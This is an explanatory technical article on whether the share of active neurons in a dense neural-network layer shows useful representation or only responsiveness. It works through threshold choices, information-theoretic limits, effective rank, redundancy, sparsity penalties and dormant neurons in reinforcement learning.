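# Does High Activation Density in a Dense Layer Show Useful Representation or Only Responsiveness?

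## What is activation density in a dense layer, and what is in dispute?

An artificial neural network converts an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small computing units that each produce one number, and these numbers are the input to the next layer. In a dense layer, every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. *A Tutorial on Deep Learning for Music Information Retrieval* (2017) lists other names for it, including fully connected layer and affine transform, and explains that "dense" refers to the connections.

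The activation density of a dense layer is the share of its neurons that are active on a given input. It is easy to measure, and some researchers take a high value as a sign that the layer holds a rich description of the input. Others object that a high value shows only that the neurons respond, not that they respond differently to different inputs or that the rest of the network uses those differences.

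### How a neuron becomes active

The usual formula for a dense layer is

a = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the vector of inputs, W is a matrix with one row of weights per neuron, b holds one constant (the bias) per neuron, and a is the vector of outputs. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds up the products and adds its bias. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps the sum if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.

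Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy layer of three neurons without biases. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another outputs 1.57. The last has only negative weights and a sum of about −3.02, which ReLU sets to zero. Two of the three neurons are active, so the activation density is 67 percent.

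A neuron is active on an input if its output exceeds a stated threshold, which is zero for ReLU. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, use this definition and infer that an inactive neuron adds nothing to the next layer, so removing it and its connections would not change the network's output for that input. (A neuron that is inactive on every input is a dead neuron.) They also argue that the zeros deserve study, since something in the input has to push an inactive neuron's sum below zero. A count of active neurons does not show what in the input made the other neurons inactive.

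"Dense" also has two uses that describe activations instead of connections. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) calls a representation dense when most of its entries are non-zero, meaning that many neurons are active at once. The other use comes from work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a model's activations from a large set of units, called latents, of which few should be active at a time. A latent is dense if it is active on a large share of tokens (the words or word fragments that a language model processes), commonly more than 10 percent. A layer with dense connections can therefore have very few active neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can have a dense latent even when almost all its other latents are inactive.

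### Density and firing rate

Activation density is the share of the layer's neurons that are active on a given input. It differs from a neuron's firing rate, which is the share of inputs on which that neuron is active. The table gives invented outputs of four ReLU neurons for two pictures of cats and two of dogs.

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Dog 1 | Dog 2 | Firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 100% |
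| Neuron B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Neuron C | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Neuron D | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 50% |
| Activation density | 75% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% on average |

The four densities and the four firing rates both average 75 percent because each average equals the number of non-zero cells (12) divided by the total number of cells (16). The average density therefore determines the average firing rate, but not how activity is spread across the neurons. Twelve non-zero cells could also come from three neurons that are always on and one dead neuron.

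Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between population sparseness (few neurons are active at a time) and lifetime sparseness (each neuron responds strongly to few stimuli). In *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011) found that theorists and experimenters define "sparse" differently, and examined the assumption that a code with high lifetime sparseness also has high population sparseness. Average lifetime and population sparseness must agree when both are measured by counting active responses, but they need not agree when measured by kurtosis, a common lifetime measure that describes the shape of a neuron's response distribution.

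A count also discards which neurons are active. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) defines a neural code by the pattern of activity that goes with each item. In the table, Cat 1 and Dog 2 have the same density, but neurons A, B and C are active for the cat and A, B and D for the dog.

### Where to put the threshold

Zero is a natural threshold for ReLU because ReLU produces exact zeros, but most recent language models use smoother functions whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z) is zero only at z = 0 and gives small negative outputs when z is negative. GELU behaves similarly. SwiGLU layers multiply each neuron's SiLU output by a second weighted sum of the same inputs, so their units are rarely exactly zero either. If every non-zero output counted as active, a layer using any of these functions would have a density near 100 percent on any input.

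So researchers have to choose a cut-off, and their choices differ. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) counts a neuron as active when the absolute value of its output exceeds a small constant, so negative outputs can count. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *On the Selective and Invariant Representation of DCNN for High-Resolution Remote Sensing*, set the threshold at the mean response, separately for each layer and image class. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a top-p rule instead of a fixed cut-off. The rule keeps the largest outputs until they make up a fraction p of the summed absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For Cat 2 in the table, the outputs sum to 6.3. The rule keeps B, A and C at p = 0.9, but only B and A at p =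 0.7. A threshold of zero would count all four. Szatkowski and colleagues then look for the sparsest setting at which a model performs almost as well as it did unmodified, so their count depends on the model's performance.

Density can change a lot with the threshold. *Deep Neural Network Initialization with Sparsity Inducing Activations* (2024) pairs shifted ReLU thresholds of 0.52, 0.84, 1.04 and 1.28 with targets of 70, 80, 85 and 90 percent zeros. Those percentages of a standard normal distribution lie below the corresponding thresholds, so if a layer's sums follow that distribution, raising the threshold from 0 to 1.28 reduces the share of active neurons from half to a tenth. In the table, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 lowers the average density from 75 to 44 percent.

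Another problem with any fixed threshold above zero is that the measured density depends on how the weights are scaled. Glorot and colleagues note that the weights and biases of a ReLU network can be rescaled across layers without changing the function it computes. The same is true of individual neurons. If we double the incoming weights and bias of C and D and halve their outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same input as before, but the average density at a threshold of 1 rises from 44 to 63 percent. Only a threshold of zero avoids this problem, which makes density figures for ReLU layers easier to compare than figures for GELU or SwiGLU layers.

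### Typical levels

Glorot and colleagues report that around 50 percent of hidden units in a ReLU network output exactly zero after random initialisation, so activation density starts at about half. Random weights that are symmetric around zero make a positive sum as likely as a negative one. For comparison, Glorot and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 to 4 percent of the brain's neurons are active at the same time.

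The share of inactive neurons after training varies widely. Szymanski and colleagues found that 48 percent of neurons were inactive on average in VGG16, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. In a small network with two convolutional layers, the share was 83 percent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 81 percent on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). These figures cover whole networks, so they don't measure dense layers alone. The VGG16 figure includes convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at each position in the image, and it counts each position as a separate neuron.

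Activation density also varies with depth. *Distill-Net* (2018) reports that the dormant share in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, rises from 57 percent in the shallowest layer to 98 percent in the last of the layers it compares. *Neurons Activation Visualization and Information Theoretic Analysis* (2019) reports the same trend in fully connected layers. For a fixed class, fewer neurons are active in deeper layers, and the combinations of active neurons become more stable.

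Recent language models with ReLU-type units have low activation density. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without penalizing activity and found that an average of 911 of 5,632 neurons, about 16 percent, were active in each feed-forward layer. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, found that 92.7 percent of activations in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H 8B were zero, leaving about 7 percent active. They also tracked a small model, Modded-NanoGPT, during training and found that the share of zeros rose from about 50 to 82 percent.

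There is no agreed threshold for "high" activation density. But an untrained ReLU layer has a density of one half, and training has lowered it well below that in several of these networks.

### What the disputed inference claims

The premise of the inference is that, averaged over inputs, a large share of the neurons in a dense layer exceeds the threshold. The conclusion is that the layer holds a useful representation, meaning that it carries information about the input that later layers use to produce the output. Reaching this conclusion from the premise requires three separate claims.

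- **The neurons respond.** Responsiveness is the tendency of a neuron to be active whatever the input is. Neuron A has it in full.
- **Their responses discriminate.** Discrimination is how far a neuron's output differs between the inputs or classes in question.
- **Later layers use the difference.** The output of the network would change if the difference went away.

High density establishes that a neuron responds, almost by definition, but the table shows why it does not establish discrimination or use. Neuron A is active on every picture and always outputs 2. If its weight to some neuron in the next layer is w, it always adds 2w there, which a bias could do instead. Neuron B is also active on every picture, but its output averages 2.9 for cats and 0.45 for dogs. Both have the same firing rate, but only B distinguishes cats from dogs. If all of B's outgoing weights were zero, it would still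 distinguish them just as well, but the network's answer would not depend on it.

Philosophers and neuroscientists draw a relevant distinction between representation as mere encoding and representation as functional use within a system. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle illustrate it in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*. Experimenters can decode houses and chairs from activity across face-selective neurons, but if the brain does not use that activity to recognise houses and chairs, it represents them only in the weaker sense of encoding them.

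They add an experiment on AlexNet, an image classifier. Two regression methods predicted the responses of a face-selective brain region about equally well from the activations of AlexNet's dense layer fc6. For each method, the researchers silenced the 1 percent of units with the largest weights and recorded which of 1,000 image categories the network then classified less well. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149, so the researchers could infer little about what the chosen units did for the network from the methods' equal success at prediction.

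Researchers have a standard tool for each sense. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to predict a label, with the network held fixed. High accuracy on new inputs means a weighted sum of the activations can recover the label, whether or not the network does so. Ablation means replacing the output of chosen neurons with an uninformative value, often zero, and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. In one case Feucht and Bau describe, removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent.

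*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) gives direct evidence that a neuron can be active without contributing much to the output. It compares neurons' activations with their contributions in ResNet-50 and a second model. The contributions are more consistently sparse than the activations, so a fair number of the neurons active on a given image contribute little.

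### The case for each reading

One argument that high density shows useful representation concerns capacity. A layer can form far more distinct patterns when many neurons can be active together than when each neuron represents a single item, which is why Glorot and colleagues call dense distributed representations "the richest". Some observations also support this view. Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, saw sparsity increase in the feature-extraction layers shortly before the error on test data began to rise. Their results from penalising sparsity support the hypothesis that reducing it improves classification, though their measure of sparsity is derived from perplexity and is not a simple count. In biology, Berkes, White and Fiser recorded from the visual cortex of ferrets at different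 ages and found that activity became less sparse with visual experience, contrary to the prediction of a sparse-coding model.

Density can also vary with the content of the input. In a language model that Cetin and colleagues trained with a mild penalty on activity, words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most neurons, and fragments of web links such as "doi" and "gov" activated the fewest. We would expect this pattern if active neurons were useful. However, the penalty probably matters here, because it favors switching off neurons whose activity does not improve the model's predictions enough to offset it. Training a layer without the penalty does not create this pressure.

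One argument against treating high density as a sign of useful representation is that half of an untrained layer's neurons are already active, so a density of 50 percent cannot by itself show learning. Glorot and colleagues, who praise the richness of dense codes, also call a dense representation "highly entangled", because almost any change in the input modifies most of its entries. Much of the activity also seems to be dispensable. Cetin and colleagues applied a penalty that cut the average number of active neurons from 911 to under 30 per layer, while mean accuracy on their test tasks went from 46.4 to 46.2 percent. This is strong evidence that the tasks do not need 911 active neurons per layer, but weaker evidence that those neurons did nothing in the original model, since the penalised model could learn during training to pack the same information into fewer units.

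Another argument comes from interpretability research, where *Sparse Transformer* (2026) had a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use only that description to predict which new examples would activate it. Neurons from an ordinary model scored 0.605, where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons from a model with the same loss that kept only its largest activations scored 43 percent higher. However, a low score doesn't prove that a neuron is merely responsive, because a neuron can discriminate well without matching any short description.

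*CASE* (2025) proposes a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. The paper counts a channel (the convolutional counterpart of a neuron) as active if its pooled activation is above 0.001. One layer had fewer than 20 active channels per class, while another had around 1,050, nearly all of its channels. The paper concludes that dense activation "may obscure discriminative attribution". But its method was still sensitive to class in the second layer, so that layer still carried class information.

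## How much can a count of active neurons tell us about the information in a layer?

Information theory puts a number on how much a neuron's on/off state reveals about a label. Let A be 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and let Y be the label, such as "cat" or "dog". Their mutual information, in bits, is

I(A;Y) = H(p) − Σ P(y) H(p_y)

where p is the neuron's firing rate over all inputs, P(y) is the share of inputs in class y, p_y is the firing rate within that class, and the sum runs over the classes. H is the binary entropy,

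H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome. It is 1 bit when p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. So H(p) is the uncertainty about the neuron's state before we know the class, and the sum is the average uncertainty that remains once we know it. The difference also equals the amount by which the neuron's state reduces uncertainty about the class.

The next table applies the formula to four invented neurons, with cats and dogs equally common.

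| Firing rate on cats | Firing rate on dogs | Overall rate p | H(p) | Average entropy within a class | I(A;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 bits |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.361 | 0.108 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.919 bits |

If a neuron has a firing rate of 0.9, its on/off state can carry between 0 and 0.108 bits of information about the class. The maximum is this low because the two class rates must average 0.9 and neither can exceed 1, so they can differ at most as 1.0 and 0.8. The maximum is 1 bit at a firing rate of 0.5, about 0.31 bits at 0.75 and only 0.01 bits at 0.99. Density therefore limits the information in on/off states but doesn't determine it, and even a neuron with a rate of 0.5 may carry none in its on/off state.

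The ceiling also depends on the labels. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is inactive on one class and active on the other nine has a firing rate of 0.9 and carries the full 0.469 bits. A neuron that is active only on that one class carries the same amount. On/off information is scarce when density is very high or very low. Foldiak and Endres note that, for binary neurons, swapping active and inactive can always bring an average activity above one half below it without losing information.

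The on/off pattern of a whole layer of n neurons with average density d can carry at most n × H(d) bits, where H is the binary entropy function. A layer of 1,000 neurons with a density of 90 percent could carry up to 469 bits, and even at 99 percent the limit is about 81 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 equally common classes takes fewer than 10 bits. So high density alone rarely rules out that a wide layer identifies the class, even if we consider only which neurons are active.

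### Neurons that are always on

The limit does not apply to the size of a neuron's output. Neuron B in the earlier cat-and-dog table was active on every picture, so its on/off state carried 0 bits about the animal, yet its output separated the cats from the dogs perfectly. Because the on/off state is computed from the output, the output carries at least as much information as the state and may carry far more.

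A ReLU neuron that is active on every input in the data can pass information on, but it adds no nonlinearity on that data. Its weighted sum z is always positive, so ReLU(z) = z and the neuron is a linear function of the previous layer's output. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) notes that ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and the joins between the pieces come from neurons that switch on or off, so an always-active neuron adds none.

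*Linearity-based neural network compression* (Dobler and Lemmerich, 2025) uses this to shrink networks. Suppose a linear neuron outputs w·x + b and has a weight v to a neuron in the next layer. It contributes v(w·x + b) = (vw)·x + vb to that neuron's input. Connecting the previous layer directly to the receiving neuron with weights vw, and adding vb to the receiving neuron's bias, contributes the same amount, so the linear neuron can be removed. This saves parameters only when a layer has many such neurons. With 100 neurons in the layers on either side, each linear neuron has 201 parameters, while the direct connections need 10,000 weights however many neurons they replace, so at least 50 neurons must be removed before the network gets smaller.

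A neuron is provably linear if its inputs, weights and bias are all non-negative. Dobler and Lemmerich checked fully connected networks trained on 61 classification tasks and found 18 neurons with positive weights and biases. All 18 were in first hidden layers, where the inputs could be negative, so none of the networks had a provably linear neuron. They then used firing rates and treated neurons above a chosen rate as linear, in layers where replacing them would save weights. On passenger data from the Titanic, the loss stayed flat until the chosen rate fell below 0.70. On Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), it stayed flat down to 0.60.

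Many highly active neurons in these two networks therefore had a nearly linear effect. That does not make them useless, because the direct connections still deliver what the neurons carried. Most of the 61 benchmark networks also kept their accuracy at a quarter of their original size, but some lost much of it, and reaching that size meant lowering the chosen rate as far as necessary. The benchmark result is probably better evidence about how little nonlinearity those tasks need than about always-active neurons.

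### The same information at different densities

Suppose a layer has to pass on a number z between −1 and 1. A single neuron can do this by computing ReLU(z + 2). It is active on every input, and the next layer recovers z by subtracting 2. A pair of neurons can do it by computing ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Exactly one of them is active unless z is zero, and the next layer recovers z by subtracting the second output from the first. For z = −0.6, the single neuron outputs 1.4 and the pair outputs 0 and 0.6. The single neuron has a density of 100 percent and the pair has a density of 50 percent, yet both preserve z exactly. The next layer can also get the absolute value of z by adding the pair's outputs, but no weighted sum could extract it from the single neuron's output.

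The pair also gives a version of Foldiak and Endres's swap for graded outputs. Because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z), we can replace a neuron that is active on 90 percent of inputs with a direct linear connection that carries z and a neuron active on the other 10 percent. This also explains why Dobler and Lemmerich could treat very active neurons as linear with little loss. The error is ReLU(−z), which is zero whenever the original neuron is active.

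Density can change even when the network's function doesn't. In a layer of 100 neurons, 50 might be active on a given input. Adding 100 neurons with zero incoming weights, zero outgoing weights and a bias of 1 raises density to 150 out of 200, or 75 percent, because the new neurons are always active. If their bias is −1 instead, they are never active, and density falls to 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. Neither change affects the network's output on any input, because the new neurons' outgoing weights are zero.

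Compression researchers use the same principle to find neurons they can remove. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) presents an algorithm that deletes neurons whose output is always zero and merges neurons that are always active, without changing what the network computes. The deletions raise activation density, and the mergers usually lower it. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have quite different densities, so we cannot infer from density alone how useful their representations are.

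### Patterns and redundancy

The capacity argument for dense codes is based on the number of possible combinations of active neurons. If exactly k of n neurons are active, there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) possible patterns. With 5 of 10 neurons active, there are 252 patterns. With 9 active there are only 10, one for each neuron that could be inactive, and with 1 active there are also 10. With all 10 active there is one. The argument therefore supports a density near one half and gives no reason to prefer 90 percent to 10 percent.

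Földiák (2002), in *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, defines a dense code as one in which about half the units are active on average, such as the binary codes that computers use for letters. Claims in this older literature that dense codes have a very high capacity refer to codes of that kind. A layer in which almost every neuron is active on every input has much less variety in its on/off patterns, although its outputs can still differ in size.

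A network may use only a small fraction of its possible activation patterns. Földiák argues that a dense code can represent far more states than any system ever encounters, so its capacity is mostly superfluous and its redundancy is usually high. An extreme case is a layer of 100 copies of one neuron that is active on half the inputs. Its average density is 50 percent, but the neurons are always all on or all off, so the layer carries at most 1 bit, whereas 100 independent neurons could carry 100 bits.

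Near-copies are easier to find than exact copies. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes a procedure that merges two neurons in a layer when their centred outputs have high enough cosine similarity and their on/off states differ on few enough inputs. The remaining neuron carries the contributions of both, and adjusting the next layer's biases corrects part of the resulting error. An ordinary count of active neurons includes both neurons, although the second adds almost nothing to the first.

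Neurons can also be informative together when each is uninformative alone. Suppose two neurons are each active half the time, agree on every cat and disagree on every dog. Either neuron alone carries 0 bits about the animal, but the pair carries 1 bit. No weighted sum of the two on/off states can separate cats from dogs, so a linear probe on those states would fail. Földiák lists this kind of nonlinear mapping as a disadvantage of dense codes, because the network needs further layers to read them. We can't measure the information in a layer by adding up single-neuron figures, since duplicate neurons make the total too high and combinations like this one make it too low.

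### Effective rank

For graded outputs, researchers often ask instead in how many independent directions a layer's activations vary. Put the activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract each neuron's mean. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, give the strength of the variation along a set of perpendicular directions. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), turn the singular values of a matrix into shares and take the exponential of their entropy:

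p_k = σ_k / Σ σ_j

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

The effective rank is 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction, and K if it is spread equally over K directions. It never exceeds the ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any variation. Roy and Vetterli illustrate the difference with a 4 × 4 matrix in which a parameter sets the correlation between components. Their formula gives an effective rank of 4 at zero correlation, about 3.1 at 0.5 and about 1.5 at 0.9, while the ordinary rank is 4 in all three cases.

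Subtracting the means matters for dense activity, although it is not part of Roy and Vetterli's definition. Neurons that are active on every input usually have a large average output, which is a component that every input shares and so cannot help tell inputs apart. In the cat-and-dog table, the average outputs account for 79 percent of the summed squares of all the activations, and the constant neuron contributes only to this shared component. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) removes the component by centring the matrix first, and *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) leaves a constant function out of its measure of network features because the function is irrelevant to the measure's purpose.

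The layer in the cat-and-dog table has four neurons and an average density of 75 percent, but its effective rank after centring is about 1.8. Most of the variation lies along one direction, in which neurons B and C are more active for cats than for dogs.

Published effective ranks are not always comparable because the term refers to several formulas. The work on molecule models squares the singular values before converting them to shares, which gives stronger directions more weight and lowers the result for the cat-and-dog table from 1.8 to 1.2. *Differential Functionalism* (2026), a paper on conscious experience, uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, (Σ σ_k²)² / Σ σ_k⁴, which is 1.1 for the same table. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based measure when both use the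 same shares, and that the two are equal when K directions are equally strong and the rest are zero.

Effective rank improves on a count of active neurons in some ways. A hundred copies of one neuron have an effective rank of 1, and adding constant or dead neurons does not change the effective rank of the centred activations. Foldiak and Endres point out that an invertible linear transform can greatly alter the sparseness of a code without affecting which outputs a linear function can compute from it. Rotations are one kind of invertible linear transform, and Roy and Vetterli prove that they do not change the effective rank.

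But effective rank, like density at a threshold above zero, can change when we rescale a neuron's weights without altering the network's function. Making neuron D's output ten times larger in this way raises the effective rank computed from squared singular values from 1.2 to 1.6. Effective rank is also computed without labels, so it can be very high for neurons that respond to unrelated noise, while a layer with an effective rank of 1 can separate two classes perfectly if its activations vary along a direction that distinguishes them.

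### What dense and sparse codes are good for

Neuroscientists have long asked what share of neurons should be active, and their answers depend on what the code is for. Földiák compares three kinds of code, including the local code, in which each item has its own neuron.

| | Local | Sparse | Dense (about half active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items it can represent | Very low | High | Very high |
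| Speed of learning | Very fast | Fast | Slow |
| Generalisation | None | Good | Good |
| Interference between items | None | Controlled | Strong |
| Tolerance of damage | None | High | Very high |
| Items represented at once | Unlimited | Several | One |

Földiák favours sparse codes as a compromise. Part of the case for them is memory capacity. In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) agree that sparse coding can increase how much some networks store, and examine how far this holds for different kinds of network. More sceptically, *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that sparse codes also have drawbacks, above all a lower capacity for generalisation, and that other features of brain circuits can provide the learning speed and memory capacity that researchers had credited to sparseness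 alone. Much of the case for sparse codes also assumes simple local learning rules. Networks trained by backpropagation adjust all their layers together, so the drawbacks of learning from a dense code in a single layer may affect them less.

Redundancy reduces the number of distinct patterns a layer uses, but it protects against noise. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate this effect for dropout, a training method that switches off a random fraction D of the neurons. If a code with capacity C has no redundancy, about C(1 − D)^N survives N layers of dropout. A redundant code can correct the errors at each layer and keep about C(1 − D), however many layers there are. With D = 0.2 and five layers, the redundant code keeps about 80 percent of the original capacity, compared with 33 percent without redundancy.

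They detect redundancy from the eigenspectrum, which lists the variances along a layer's main directions from largest to smallest. The more steeply the spectrum falls, the fewer directions carry most of the variation. In an image network trained without dropout, it fell more gradually in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Higher dropout generally made it steeper, as the theory predicts, and random projections of the activations then accounted for more of the variance in the input. So a layer with a low effective rank may be storing less information, or it may be storing the same information more robustly.

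A similar question arises with recordings from the brain. *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019) found that in awake mice the variance along the nth principal component fell roughly as 1/n, between the nearly flat spectrum of an efficient code and the steep one of a robust code. A reanalysis, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), concludes that the variance falls faster than 1/n in the later components and that the code has substantially fewer dimensions. The disagreement is partly statistical, because small variances are hard to estimate from noisy responses when there are more neurons than trials. Measuring the effective rank of a wide layer on a small set of inputs raises part of the same problem.

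Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, used a mathematical model to calculate the Fisher information, which limits how precisely a decoder can estimate the input. It stayed constant as the spectrum flattened past the critical slope. Theorists had expected such codes to be fragile, because tiny changes in the input would cause large changes in activity, but the strong, slowly varying directions remained intact, so a decoder that relied on them still worked. The flatter codes used more energy, since they needed more total activity for the same precision. In that model, activity beyond a certain point adds nothing to what a decoder can learn about the input.

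A code can also be efficient for the network but hard for people to read. Marshall and Kirchner expect nearly optimal codes to be very difficult to interpret because they reuse each neuron for many unrelated purposes. They also show that, for some tasks, an optimal code can almost never be decoded in a practical amount of time. An efficient dense code could be one reason short descriptions predicted the activity of an ordinary language model's neurons so poorly.

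Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli*, compared fully connected and convolutional layers in VGG, an image classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured sparseness by kurtosis, which is high when a few neurons respond much more strongly than the rest. The fully connected layers were much less sparse than the last convolutional layer, and Dong and Hu suggest that these layers represent features typical of a category rather than details of individual objects. If that is right, less sparse activity goes with a representation better suited to classification. But the last convolutional layer has 100,352 neurons and the first two fully connected layers have 4,096 each, and Dong and Hu warn that such conclusions can change substantially with the number of neurons sampled.

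## Do networks with more active neurons learn or perform better?

If active neurons are generally useful, networks with more of them should learn faster or perform better, other things being equal. Huesmann and colleagues claim that in image classifiers, "dense activations can enable discriminative feature learning". Research on reinforcement learning supports a related claim, that networks lose the ability to learn when too many of their neurons become inactive.

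### A penalty against sparse activity

Huesmann and colleagues calculate sparsity from the neurons' weighted sums, before ReLU. For a dense layer of D neurons with sums z₁, z₂ and so on, the formula is

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

sparsity = 1 − exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i) / D

The first line turns the sums into positive shares that add up to 1. The exponential in the second line is the perplexity of those shares, calculated the same way as effective rank. Sparsity is 0 when all the sums are equal and approaches 1 − 1/D when one neuron has almost all of the total.

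This formula measures how even the sums are, not how many neurons are active. If four neurons all have a sum of 1, sparsity is 0 and ReLU leaves all four active. If they all have a sum of −1, sparsity is still 0 but none is active. Sparsity also depends on the scale of the sums. Sums of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give a sparsity of 0.36. Multiplying them by 3 raises it to 0.69, and multiplying them by 0.1 lowers it to 0.006. Two of the four neurons are active in all three cases, and the next layer could undo the scaling with its own weights.

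Huesmann and colleagues trained a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The loss on test images began to rise after the fourth pass through the training data, shortly after sparsity jumped in the second convolutional layer. When they replaced half of the test images with training images, the test loss no longer showed the overfitting, but sparsity still rose. Their sparsity measure therefore looks useful as a warning sign. But a classifier that already fits its training images can often lower its training loss further by making its outputs larger, and larger sums would raise this measure even if the same neurons stayed active.

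To test whether sparsity matters for overfitting, they added a term to the training loss that rewards high perplexity in every layer except the last. Sparsity fell close to zero shortly before epoch 15, and the test loss did not climb again in 300 epochs. The table compares the highest test accuracy the network reached with this training and with other training methods.

| Training method | Highest test accuracy |
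|---|---|
| Penalty on sparsity | 51.2% |
| Batch normalisation | 49.5% |
| Dropout | 40.3% |
| No regularisation | 38.5% |
| L1 penalty on weights | 32.7% |
| L2 penalty on weights | 28.7% |

This is more than a correlation, because changing the training objective prevented the overfitting. However, besides changing the number of active neurons, the penalty also discouraged large differences between the sums, and that may be what helped. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's sums to a standard range, came within two percentage points without rewarding evenly spread activity.

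The comparison has other weaknesses. The penalised network trained for 300 epochs and the others for 30, which gave it ten times as long to reach a high peak accuracy. Most of the others were overfitting before epoch 20, so more training might not have helped them, but accuracy can keep rising after the test loss starts to increase. The L1 and L2 networks did worse than the network with no regularisation, which suggests that the strength of those penalties was poorly tuned for the task.

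The claim about discriminative features needs even more evidence. Huesmann and colleagues point out that a network could satisfy their penalty by making all its filters respond identically, which would reduce its predictive power, so they kept the penalty weak enough to avoid this. A layer of identical neurons would have a sparsity of zero, so low sparsity alone is not evidence that a layer discriminates between classes. The high accuracy shows that the penalised network as a whole separates the classes well, but not that it does so because of its extra activity.

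### Neurons that fall silent during training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays video games, to choose actions that earn rewards. In many methods, a network learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. It learns partly from its own earlier estimates, so its training targets keep changing.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a growing share of the neurons in such networks become almost or completely inactive. They give each neuron a score,

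s_i = E|h_i| / ((1/H) Σ E|h_k|)

where h_i is the neuron's output, E is the average over inputs, H is the number of neurons in the layer and the sum runs over all of them. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The scores in a layer average 1, which makes layers comparable. In a ReLU layer with τ = 0, only dead neurons count as dormant.

The share of dormant neurons is a weak indicator of density. A neuron active on one input in a thousand is not dormant at τ = 0, so a layer could have a density of 0.1 percent and no dormant neurons.

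The score also ranks neurons by the size of their output, whether or not that output is informative. In the earlier cat-and-dog table, neurons A, B, C and D score 1.78, 1.49, 0.47 and 0.27. A scores highest, although it has the same output for every picture. If we divide C's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiply its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but C's score falls to 0.05. C would then count as dormant at τ = 0.1, the threshold in most of the paper's performance tests, even though it is active on both cats and neither dog.

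Sokar and colleagues found that the percentage of dormant neurons rose steadily during training in DQN, an agent that learns to play Atari games. To find the cause, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time. When they repeatedly shuffled the labels, the number rose, with a sharp increase at each shuffle. An agent that learned from a fixed record of past games also developed dormant neurons, but giving it fixed random targets made the number fall. Changing targets, rather than changing inputs, therefore seem to be the main cause.

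Dormant neurons tended to stay dormant, and pruning them during training did not affect the agent's performance, which is good evidence that they were contributing nothing. Dormancy seems to impair later learning, however. Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent, and it did worse than a newly initialised network. But the two networks also differed in all their other weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dormancy.

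### Recycling dormant neurons

Their remedy, ReDo, checks for dormant neurons at regular intervals, gives each one new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If τ = 0, this leaves the network's output unchanged. A recycled neuron can be active immediately, but like the always-active neurons added in the earlier example, it has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights.

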